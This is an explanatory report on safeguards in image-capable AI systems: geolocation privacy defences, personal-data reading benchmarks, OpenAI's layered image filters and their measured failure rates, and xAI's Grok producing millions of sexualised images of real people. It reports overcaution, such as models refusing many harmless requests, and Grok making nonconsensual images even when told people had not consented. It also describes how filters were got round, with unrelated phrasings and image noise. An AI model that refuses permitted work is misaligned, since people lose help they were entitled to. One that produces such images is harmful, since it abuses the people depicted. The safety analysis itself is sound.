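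A written instruction that described the three levels of risk and told the model to refuse worked better, but it made o3 refuse too often. o3 stopped answering Level 3 photographs altogether, and the share of harmless photographs it answered fell from 100% to 32%. GPT-4.1 still answered 98% of the harmless photographs, but also 54% of those at Level 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best balance, answering 82% of the harmless photographs and 10% of those at Level 3.

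People can also alter a picture before posting it. When the researchers blurred the obvious clues in a small selection of photographs, the share that o3 placed within 564 metres fell from 47% to 7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell only from 50% to 25%. Random noise made o3 misread the street names Edgewood and Norwood, but with more noise it relied on other clues instead of the signs and its accuracy partly recovered. Noise designed to mislead the models kept them from placing any of five pictures precisely. It also left them unable to read a road sign or count flowerpots, so it would spoil the picture for other uses.

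### Matching the detail to the scene

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* that a blanket ban on locating photographs would block legitimate uses, and that the right amount of detail depends on what the picture shows. For example, a model should give the exact location of a famous bridge but might name at most the country for a private garden. Yang and colleagues found that models often reveal too much in sensitive settings.

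A provider that limits how precisely its model may locate a photograph needs a way to judge how detailed an answer is. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, 2024) tested how well models could moderate conversations in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, worked out where photographs were taken. Ready-made models did as well as specially trained ones at detecting when a conversation had revealed a country or city, but detecting finer details, such as the name of a restaurant, seemed to require training on labelled examples.

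Researchers have also tried building the judgement into the model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, use three levels of detail: nothing as specific as a country, a country or city, and an exact place. They found that a model's internal numbers often indicate the right level even when its answer ignores it. Just before the model starts to write, their program takes these numbers as a vector $h$, subtracts the average vector $\bar h$, and measures how far the result lies along a direction $a$ that runs from permissive scenes to private ones:

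$$u = (h-\bar h)\cdot a$$

If $u$ is high, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers as it writes to make its answers vaguer. If $u$ is low, the program adjusts them to make the answers more exact, and for values in between it leaves the model alone. This method, called steering, requires no retraining. The results below compare answers from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with people's judgements of the right level of detail.

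| Defence | Right level | Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Written privacy policy | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Further training | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

The written policy hardly helped. Steering removed about a third of the excessive answers with little downside. Further training removed more but made the model too vague more than twice as often. Even with the best of these defences, the model gave the wrong level of detail for over a third of the photographs. The defences are also based only on the scene, so a man who uploads a picture of his former partner outside a well-known café would still get the exact location.

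### Personal data that is already in the picture

Some pictures contain personal data, such as a password on a sticky note. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would read such data out. They made 500 pictures of sticky notes with invented personal details, which covered eight types, including phone numbers, passwords and American Social Security numbers. In each case, the user claimed that the information was their own and asked for help reading it. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction to protect personal data, and ran both versions on about 25 real screenshots and documents.

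| Model | Sticky notes | With instruction | Real images | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

Claude added a warning afterwards in 89% of the cases where it read out the data. The models also differed in which types of data they read out. GPT-5.2 read out every date of birth but only 2% of the card numbers, while Grok 4 read out no email addresses but 77% of the PINs.

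The protective instruction worked almost everywhere except on Gemini's sticky notes, where the rate didn't change at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that something about the notes' design made the instruction fail, since it worked on real images. An unchanged rate is odd enough that a fault in the test is also possible. The rates of zero on real images are uncertain too, because with 25 images the true rate could be as high as 13%.

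When the researchers supplied the same kinds of data as plain text in 48 items, Gemini's rate rose to 89.6% and GPT-5.2's to 66.7%. The instruction reduced both to zero. The researchers think models are more cautious with pictures, but misreading the pictures could explain part of the difference, because the test counted a number with a wrong or missing digit as safe.

#### Whether reading it out is a leak

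A person who uploads a screenshot already has everything in it, so a model that reads out the phone number reveals nothing new, and it helps a user with poor eyesight. By this reasoning, Grok's refusals are the failures in the table and Claude's answers are mostly good service. Locating a photograph is different because it may tell the user something they could not have found in the picture themselves.

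The argument in *VisualLeakBench* is stronger when the claim of ownership is false, as when somebody photographs a note on a colleague's desk. Even then, a person who can read the note doesn't need the model. The risk is more serious when the model is an agent that reads thousands of documents and passes the text to other programs, which may store it or send it on. But *VisualLeakBench* tested only the models' replies, not what an agent would do with them.

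Other researchers have also counted such replies as privacy failures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, separate "disclosure", where a model repeats data from the user's own picture, from "retention", where it reveals data learned in training. In their test, the open model Idefics2 disclosed email addresses in 84% of direct requests and revealed memorised ones in 33%. The lower figure is more worrying because those addresses belonged to people who weren't in the user's picture. Some of the "disclosures" were replies to ordinary office requests, such as a bank employee asking for a number on a loan application.

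A defence that treats all personal data alike would block legitimate work too. In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025) edited the weights that respond most strongly to personal data so that models would refuse tasks involving it. The edited models refused 93.3% of these tasks, with little effect on unrelated ones. The tests included scanned emails and CVs, so a user who wanted help with their own CV might well be refused.

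### Refusing to name a face

Companies have been stricter about identifying people in photographs than about identifying where the photographs were taken. When OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, it reported that the model could be made to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. Its tests covered celebrities and politicians as well as private individuals, whereas the April 2025 statement promised safeguards only for private individuals.

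A ban on naming anyone is easier to apply than a rule that allows naming celebrities, because the model only has to detect that the user wants a name for a face. With an exception for celebrities, it first has to determine whether the person is famous, and it may give a private person the name of an actor they resemble. Under either rule, a model can still read a person's name from a badge.

Refusing to name a face also does little to protect someone whose name the user already knows. A stalker who follows a person's social media account, for example, only needs the model to work out where a photograph was taken.

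### Rescuers, journalists and stalkers

Locating photographs can help with disaster response, navigation and geography teaching, as Grainge, Waheed and colleagues note in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. Journalists also use it to check whether a picture of an explosion comes from the city in its caption. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* acknowledges that the technology has good and bad uses, but warns about tracking and threats to women in particular.

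These models help professionals locate photographs faster, but many professionals could already do this without them, and they can check a guess against maps and satellite pictures. The models make a bigger difference to people without training, including those who want to find someone who is hiding from them. This is a reason to limit exact answers for pictures of homes, which would leave most news photographs unaffected.

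Such a limit would still hinder rescuers in emergencies. If a family posts a picture from the roof of their flooded house, rescuers need the exact location of a private home with identifiable people in it. *Doxing via the Lens* would class that photograph as Level 3, the kind for which a protective model should most restrict location answers. A provider could exempt rescue services, but it would have to approve them in advance.

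## OpenAI's image generator and its layers of checks

Generated pictures are usually easier to filter than place names, because most harmful pictures look harmful. OpenAI also runs its image generator on its own servers, so users can't remove the filters as they could remove Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. Unlike DALL·E, GPT-4o could follow detailed instructions and put legible text into a picture. It could also alter an uploaded photograph. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) warned that, without safeguards, the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or draw instructions for making weapons.

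OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the service's output at 4 billion images a week, so even rare failures add up. If one image in a million broke the rules and still reached a user, that would be 4,000 a week.

### What each check can see

The chat model receives the request first, along with the rest of the conversation, and can decline to start the image generator. If a user complains about a classmate and then asks for "a funny picture of her", the chat model has those complaints as context, while the later checks receive only what reaches the image tool.

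Once the chat model calls the image tool, classifiers examine the prompt and can block it. This guards against the chat model's mistakes. A user may persuade the chat model to accept a request it should have declined, but the prompt it sends to the image tool will often still break the rules.

Checks on uploaded pictures can find what the prompt leaves out, such as the fact that the person in a photograph is a child. OpenAI compares uploads with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. If it confirms a match, it rejects the picture, reports it to the American clearing house for such material and bans the account. It also uses a Thorn classifier to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet.

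The check on the finished image can catch things that nobody asked for, such as a medieval battle that comes out gorier than the policy allows. It can also catch harmful text inside a picture, such as information about weapons, that a filter on the chatbot's written replies would miss. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) reports that a bioweapons expert reviewed infographics and other pictures made from prompts about dangerous substances, and judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI now applies a biological-risk policy to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs.

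Some abuse gets past all these checks because the harm isn't visible. OpenAI acknowledges that a user could bully somebody with a picture whose meaning only the victim would understand, and it relies on people to report such cases. It also adds metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, which can help show where a picture came from but don't stop anyone from making it.

### Stricter rules for pictures of children

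When the GPT-4o image generator launched, it could draw a realistic child from a text description, but OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded realistic pictures of children. To enforce this, the company built a classifier that sorts uploads by whether they contain no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. A photograph of a parent with a child should be classified as containing a child.

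OpenAI tested the classifier on almost 4,000 images, of which 1,113 showed realistic children. It recognised 97% of these and missed about 33. Its precision was 80%, so it also labelled about 270 other images as children. It recognised only 77.6% of the adults. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs. The share of child labels that are wrong may be higher in real use, where children probably don't outnumber adults as they did in the test.

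If the classifier misclassifies a child as an adult, a separate classifier still checks the generated picture for sexual content involving minors. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, with guidance on building it into a wider child-safety system.

OpenAI further limits what users can create if it believes they are under 18. These limits include blocks on some violent or extremist material that it would allow an adult to make.

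### What refusals by the chat model added

For the 2025 launch, OpenAI tested its checks on three sets of prompts. The first came from outside testers, who tried to defeat the safeguards by hand. OpenAI generated the second automatically to cover each part of its policy, and based the third on real-world scenarios. It ran each set twice, once with only the filters (the checks on prompts and finished images) and once with the chat model also able to refuse.

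| Prompts | Checks | Unsafe output | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside testers | Filters and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatic | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Automatic | Filters and chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

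On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe outputs but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, where the tradeoff was starkest, unsafe outputs fell from 8.6% to 4.8% while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, wrongful refusals rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and art, so the chat model has to distinguish violent pictures by their purpose, which the company admits is difficult.

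The real-world prompts produced very few wrongful refusals, which suggests that most ordinary users seldom met one. But they also produced the highest rate of unsafe output, which is odd for the set not designed as an attack. OpenAI doesn't explain this. It also doesn't say how many prompts in each set broke its rules, so readers can't calculate recall from the figures.

OpenAI loosened some of its rules at the same launch. It had tried to stop DALL·E from drawing any public figure, but it let the new generator draw adult public figures unless they opted out. A picture that would have counted as a failure under the old policy might therefore count as a success under the new one. OpenAI became stricter about art, however, and refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

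In *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for wrongful refusals, the web version of DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% of harmless prompts, the most of the five image models tested. It also responded safely to 82.5% of harmful prompts. Models that refused more harmless prompts also tended to handle more harmful ones safely (rank correlation 0.898). The benchmark's prompts differ from OpenAI's, so the drop from 51.7% to 14.4% is weak evidence that the newer system refuses less.

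### How much a second filter helps

The card for Images 2.0 shows what the filters themselves achieved, which the 2025 tests couldn't do because they always had the filters on. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had an automated grader judge each picture ten times, and worked out which pictures each filter would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing. It ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden pictures to measure recall well.

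| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both filters | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image filter | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt filter | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt filter and the image filter cut the share of attempts that ended in a forbidden picture from 22.0% to 0.9%. The image filter was stronger, but without the prompt filter, 87 forbidden pictures would have got through instead of 27.

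The two filters also failed on largely different pictures. If their failures had been independent, about 20 pictures in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode would have gotten past both, close to the actual 27 and 58. Their weaknesses probably differ because one filter checks the request and the other checks the picture.

The filters had lower recall in thinking mode, catching 87.5% of forbidden pictures compared with 96.1% in standard mode. But forbidden pictures got through at almost the same overall rate, 0.8%, because the thinking model made far fewer of them. OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. The forbidden pictures it still made were presumably less obvious, and so harder for a filter to catch.

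All these numbers depend on the automated grader. If it misses the same kinds of harmful pictures as the filters, those pictures will count as safe.

### Results by type of content

OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. Its card divides the results by type of content. These are some of the figures for Sunburst, alongside the share of forbidden pictures that Images 2.0 let through in the same test.

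| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 2.56% |
| Crime and other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
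| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

The system answered nine in ten political prompts with an acceptable picture, but it relied almost entirely on blocking to prevent sexual pictures. Among prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, the checks stopped more than 99% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those about crime and other wrongdoing, perhaps because a diagram that explains how to steal something can look like any other diagram.

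Images 2.5 seems safer than its predecessor, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the rate of forbidden pictures shown was statistically significant. Some of the prompt sets were small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the drop from 2.56% to zero would be a difference of one picture.

Images 2.0, the baseline, let through 0.9% in its own card and 1.64% in this one because OpenAI had changed the test, so figures from different cards shouldn't be compared directly. Images 2.6, which can also make short animations, replaced Images 2.5 in November.

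### What the cards leave out

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how many harmless requests the system refused, although the 2025 addendum did. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a lower rate of forbidden pictures came from more accurate filtering or just more blocking.

OpenAI also doesn't report in the cards how often users request or receive forbidden images. The tests used only prompts designed to cause trouble, and OpenAI warns that the results don't reflect ordinary traffic. The company built a set of 772 images to test its biological-risk filter but reported only that the filter's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters.

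The most important gap is that the cards give no separate result for deepfakes, even though OpenAI considers them the main new danger. The Images 2.5 card groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and jailbreak attempts in a single category. Neither card gives results for pictures of children, though both mention extra evaluations for them.

### An outside test of photo editing

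*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study by researchers outside OpenAI, tested how well image editors respond to both the uploaded picture and the wording of the request. It gave OpenAI's editor, Google's editor and two versions of Qwen a mix of safe and unsafe pictures and asked for various changes. OpenAI's editor blocked 81.6% of the edits with a harmful purpose, and Google's blocked 87.1%. The Qwen models almost never refused.

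OpenAI's editor blocked only 22.4% of requests for a neutral change to an unsafe picture. It also blocked 11.5% of benign edits to safe pictures, some of which merely touched on a theme such as violence. The researchers conclude that these systems' decisions depend far more on the wording of the request than on the picture.

An unsafe picture roughly doubled the refusal rate of OpenAI's editor, so "vision-blind" is a little too strong. Allowing a neutral edit isn't always a mistake, since a newspaper might have good reason to crop or brighten a violent photograph, and doing so doesn't make it more violent. Still, OpenAI says it checks every uploaded picture, and the test suggests that harmful wording is much more likely than a harmful upload to trigger a block.

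### When a model can draw what it cannot describe

A text-only check has another weakness, which comes from how multimodal models learn. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. They checked the drawings and descriptions against a list of requirements made from each poster. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements, and the descriptions failed 45%. In the poster for the second Harry Potter film, for example, Harry holds a sword. ChatGPT drew the poster almost perfectly but wrote that he was holding a wand.

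Most of the errors in the descriptions were invented details, even though the researchers had told the model to put accuracy ahead of completeness. They named the problem after aphasia, a disorder in which a person loses the ability to produce or understand language. They suspect the problem comes from the training data, where a film's title is more likely to appear beside its poster than beside a detailed description of the poster.

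To rule out other causes, the researchers trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people by name. They changed only the language part of each model, so anything it learned had to be stored there. Both models drew the people's hair, eyes and accessories with good accuracy, but did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

Aerni and colleagues then tested what this could mean for safety, using a model trained with text alone to refuse requests for an unsafe concept. The model refused when a request used the concept's common name, but still drew the concept when the request referred to it by an unrelated expression. This was a controlled experiment on a stand-in model, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT or any other commercial product fails in the same way.

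The experiment suggests that developers can't assume safety training on text will carry over to pictures. Removing written descriptions of something from the training data may not be enough either, if the pictures remain. Checking a model's description of what it is about to draw would also be unwise, because the description may be wrong in the details that matter.

A separate prompt filter might recognise an expression that the image model fails to refuse, but only if the filter's developers or training data had linked that expression to the harmful concept. A filter on the finished picture doesn't need that link, since it can judge what the picture shows whatever words produced it. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image filter caught 129 forbidden pictures in standard mode that the prompt filter would have allowed. OpenAI doesn't say why those prompts would have passed, and many may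 simply have been vague.

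## Grok's sexualised images of real people

OpenAI's checks stopped nearly all forbidden sexual images in the company's own tests. xAI's Grok had much weaker protection at the start of 2026, and in less than two weeks it posted millions of sexualised images on X, the social network xAI then owned. Many were altered photographs of real women, and some appeared to show children. Users could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

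### From one-click editing to the January block

xAI already allowed some sexual content. In August 2025, it introduced a "spicy mode" that let users make nude pictures on Grok's own website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit. During December, more and more people on X asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Use of the image tool rose sharply on December 29, shortly after Elon Musk announced that users could edit any picture on X with one click, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) recounts. Two days later, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made.

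In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. It made more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

AI Forensics collected 50,000 image requests between December 25 and January 1 and found that users could get sexualised images with simple, direct wording, without a jailbreak. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else's post, and 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men.

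X then restricted the tool in two steps.

| Date | What X changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| January 8–9 | Only paying users could make or edit pictures through Grok's account on X | Paying users could still undress people, and Grok's website was still free |
| January 14 | Grok's account on X stopped editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere | Grok's separate app and website still made such pictures |
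| January 14 | X blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal | Users elsewhere could still generate them |

The first restriction considerably reduced the number of pictures. Verified users had made only 22% of them before the change, so X had cut off the accounts responsible for most of the rest. X called the limit an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). A paying user is easier to identify than an anonymous one and has more to lose from a ban. But anyone willing to pay could still make the same pictures, and AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the ability to make them.

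*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the second restriction treated editing and generating images separately. The ban on editing applied everywhere, while the ban on generating depended on local law. X could enforce the editing ban more easily, because an edit starts with a photograph and the system only has to recognise that it shows a real person. When a user describes a person in words, the system has to determine whether that person exists.

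Sexualised pictures became less common on X. The share of Grok's pictures in the AI Forensics sample that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% by January 13–14. X announced the editing ban on January 14, so much of the drop probably came before the announcement. X may have switched on some measures early, or the paying users who remained may have requested different kinds of pictures.

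The ban also had gaps, and some pictures that Grok had already posted stayed online. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised pictures of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in its sample were still on X on January 15. Even when X had removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could still see the picture.

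### The app, the website and later tests

The most explicit material came from Grok's website and app, not its account on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the website and app, and the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity. They included deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who might have been minors, which the group reported to the French authorities. These conversations may not be typical of how people use Grok, but they show what it would produce. On January 20, nearly a week after the block on X, Grok could still make sexualised pictures of people.

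In January, X said that xAI would also stop the app from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing wherever such pictures were illegal. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* found that people in the United States could still make them in the app. This did not necessarily break the promise, because it depended on local law.

After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok dozens of prompts, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In private conversations, Grok still produced sexualised pictures of real people, even when the reporters warned that those people had not consented or could be harmed (Gairola, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, 2026). The reporters chose their prompts to test the limits, so the result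 is weak evidence of how often ordinary users received such pictures in February.

In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos, which the campaign group NCOSE (2026) cited as evidence that the abuse was continuing. In June, WIRED reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of well-known women. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. The deepfakes' presence online in June doesn't prove that Grok made them after January. But even if they were all older, xAI had left them up for months and removed them only after a journalist pointed them out.

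### How many pictures there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling these counts up to the full total gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

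#### The margin of error

A different random sample would have contained slightly more or fewer than 101 such pictures. If $N$ is the total number of pictures, $n$ the size of the sample and $k$ the number found, the 95% range is approximately

$$N\,\frac{k}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{N}{n}\sqrt{k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)}$$

For $k = 101$, the square root is about 10, so the margin is about 20 pictures in the sample, or 4,500 in the total, which gives a range of about 18,800 to 27,900. For all sexualised pictures, the same formula gives a margin of about 31,000, or about 1% of the estimated 3 million.

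The estimate is also subject to classification error. The group classified the pictures with an AI model, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and reported an F1 of 95%. If the model wrongly flagged as many pictures as it missed, the errors would cancel out. If all the errors were in one direction, the true total could be as low as about 2.7 million or as high as about 3.3 million. This uncertainty is about ten times as large as the sampling error.

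The count of children may be too low. People checked the pictures that the AI-assisted process had picked out and kept only those that clearly showed somebody under 18. This removed false alarms but could not recover children whom the process had missed. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), the best of three detectors recognised only 75.3% of the pictures that contained a child. If the group's process had missed the same share, the true figure would be about 31,000, but this is only an illustration because the pictures in that test were very different from Grok's.

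In a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok made in late December, AI Forensics identified 30 (0.15%) that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing who looked 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a higher rate, 0.5%. The two groups used different definitions and mostly different dates, so neither result disproves the other. But the gap is much larger than sampling error alone could explain, and the figure of 23,000 is less certain than its margin of error implies.

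#### What the group counted

The group counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as pictures with sexual poses or fluids, so an ordinary beach scene could count. The group did not examine the users' prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many pictures were edits and how many Grok had made from text alone. It also could not tell whether the people had consented or whether an original was already sexualised.

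Some later accounts claim more than the group did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The group's figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and it covered sexualised pictures of people who looked like children. Some of those pictures may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The group also took steps to avoid viewing such material.

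Separate evidence suggests that some pictures did meet that definition. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that in January, analysts at a British child-safety organisation found images of girls aged 11 to 13 that were criminal under British law and appeared to come from Grok's image tool. The analysts found them through a dark web forum whose users boasted of having made them with Grok, so these images are in addition to those in the sample from X.

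#### The New York Times count

Conger and colleagues separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million pictures Grok posted from December 31 to January 8, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. They based this conservative estimate on 525,000 pictures posted from January 1 to 7. They used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

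The two estimates are compatible. The higher one covers 11 days instead of nine, includes men and children, and uses a broad definition of "sexualised". The AI Forensics sample further supports the lower one. In that sample, 53% of the pictures showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women, so about 43% of the pictures showed women in minimal clothing.

None of these studies measured consent. The strongest evidence about it is indirect. Almost all the requests were replies to other people's posts, and women complained publicly about what Grok had done to their photographs. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million pictures showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, there would be 180,000 such pictures. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though those were presumably much more explicit than Grok's typical picture.

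### Why a classifier can see nudity but not consent

Suppose a woman who sells swimwear uploads a photograph of herself and asks for an edited version showing her in a new bikini. A stranger then copies the same photograph from her shop's website, makes the same request and gets an identical picture. A classifier given only the request and the pictures must score both cases the same, however accurately it recognises skin, clothing or poses, because nothing in them shows whether the woman agreed to the edit.

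A provider can look for other evidence of consent. X knows who posted each photograph, so it could have refused to let anyone else edit it without the poster's permission. This would have stopped many of the requests in December, but not those from people who saved a photograph and uploaded it themselves. A provider could also ask users to confirm that they have consent, but someone who wants to humiliate a colleague will lie. Comparing the face in the picture with a verified photograph of the user would work better, but the company would have to collect biometric data.

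Banning all edits that put real people in revealing clothing, as X eventually did on its own site, is simpler because the system doesn't have to judge consent. Swimwear sellers lose a useful tool, but that seems minor compared with the harm to people whose photographs others would alter.

Even this rule needs a definition of revealing clothing, as the leotards showed. It also leaves out some serious harms, such as AI Forensics' example of an AI picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A nudity classifier would probably give that picture a low score, because it exposes only her hair.

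However, existing classifiers could have caught most of the sexualised pictures in January. The researchers counted the pictures with AI models that anyone could have used. If xAI had run a similar check before posting each picture, with 95% recall and 95% precision, it would have stopped about 2.85 million of the 3 million sexualised pictures. It would also have wrongly blocked about 150,000 of the other 1.6 million, or 9%. Such high precision was realistic because nearly two-thirds of all the pictures were sexualised.

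Such a filter would also have blocked pictures that people had agreed to, and the studies can't show how many there were. But in the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that the people had not consented, and it made the pictures anyway. Because the requests included this information, the failure was one of refusal training or policy.

### xAI's safeguards and its replies

In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that xAI had launched Grok's image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about possible privacy harms. xAI launched the tool in July 2025 but did not finish its privacy assessment until March 2026, according to *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*, a summary by the law firm MLT Aikins. By then the worst of the episode was over. Even so, the commissioner found that the assessment did not accurately reflect the risks.

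xAI may also have had very few people working on the problem. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month at the end of that year. A small team can still install a good filter, particularly one that another company has built, so the number doesn't by itself explain the failure. It would have made it harder to test a new editing feature before launch or to respond over a holiday.

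Plaintiffs suing xAI go further, alleging that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". These are allegations, not part of the Canadian findings. If the claim about training data were true, an output filter would have to suppress something that xAI had taught the model directly.

European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X described some protections, including a service that blocks known intimate images, but that service could not catch Grok's new images.

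The companies' public replies put much of the responsibility on users. On January 3, Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that, a few days later, the Associated Press received an automated reply from xAI and a statement from X about its action against illegal content. When X announced the editing ban, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. xAI also called what had happened an isolated lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards. That description is hard to accept because Grok produced millions of pictures over many days.

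Grok's account posted an apology on December 28 for sexualised pictures of two young girls. A chatbot can write an apology without anyone at the company approving it or changing anything, though some readers may have taken this one as a statement from the company.

### The legal position in December 2026

#### Britain

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is still investigating X under the Online Safety Act. The investigation began on January 12 and has a wide scope, which includes illegal content and the protection of children from pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

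On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some users could see age-restricted pornography without proving they were adults, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The case still covers intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, which were the main concerns in January.

Ofcom has not yet found that X broke the law. Before ruling that it did, Ofcom must publish its provisional view and give the company a chance to respond. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to have the site blocked in Britain.

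#### The European Union's platform rules

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On January 8, it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. When Vergnolle wrote about the case on December 3, the Commission had not announced a decision.

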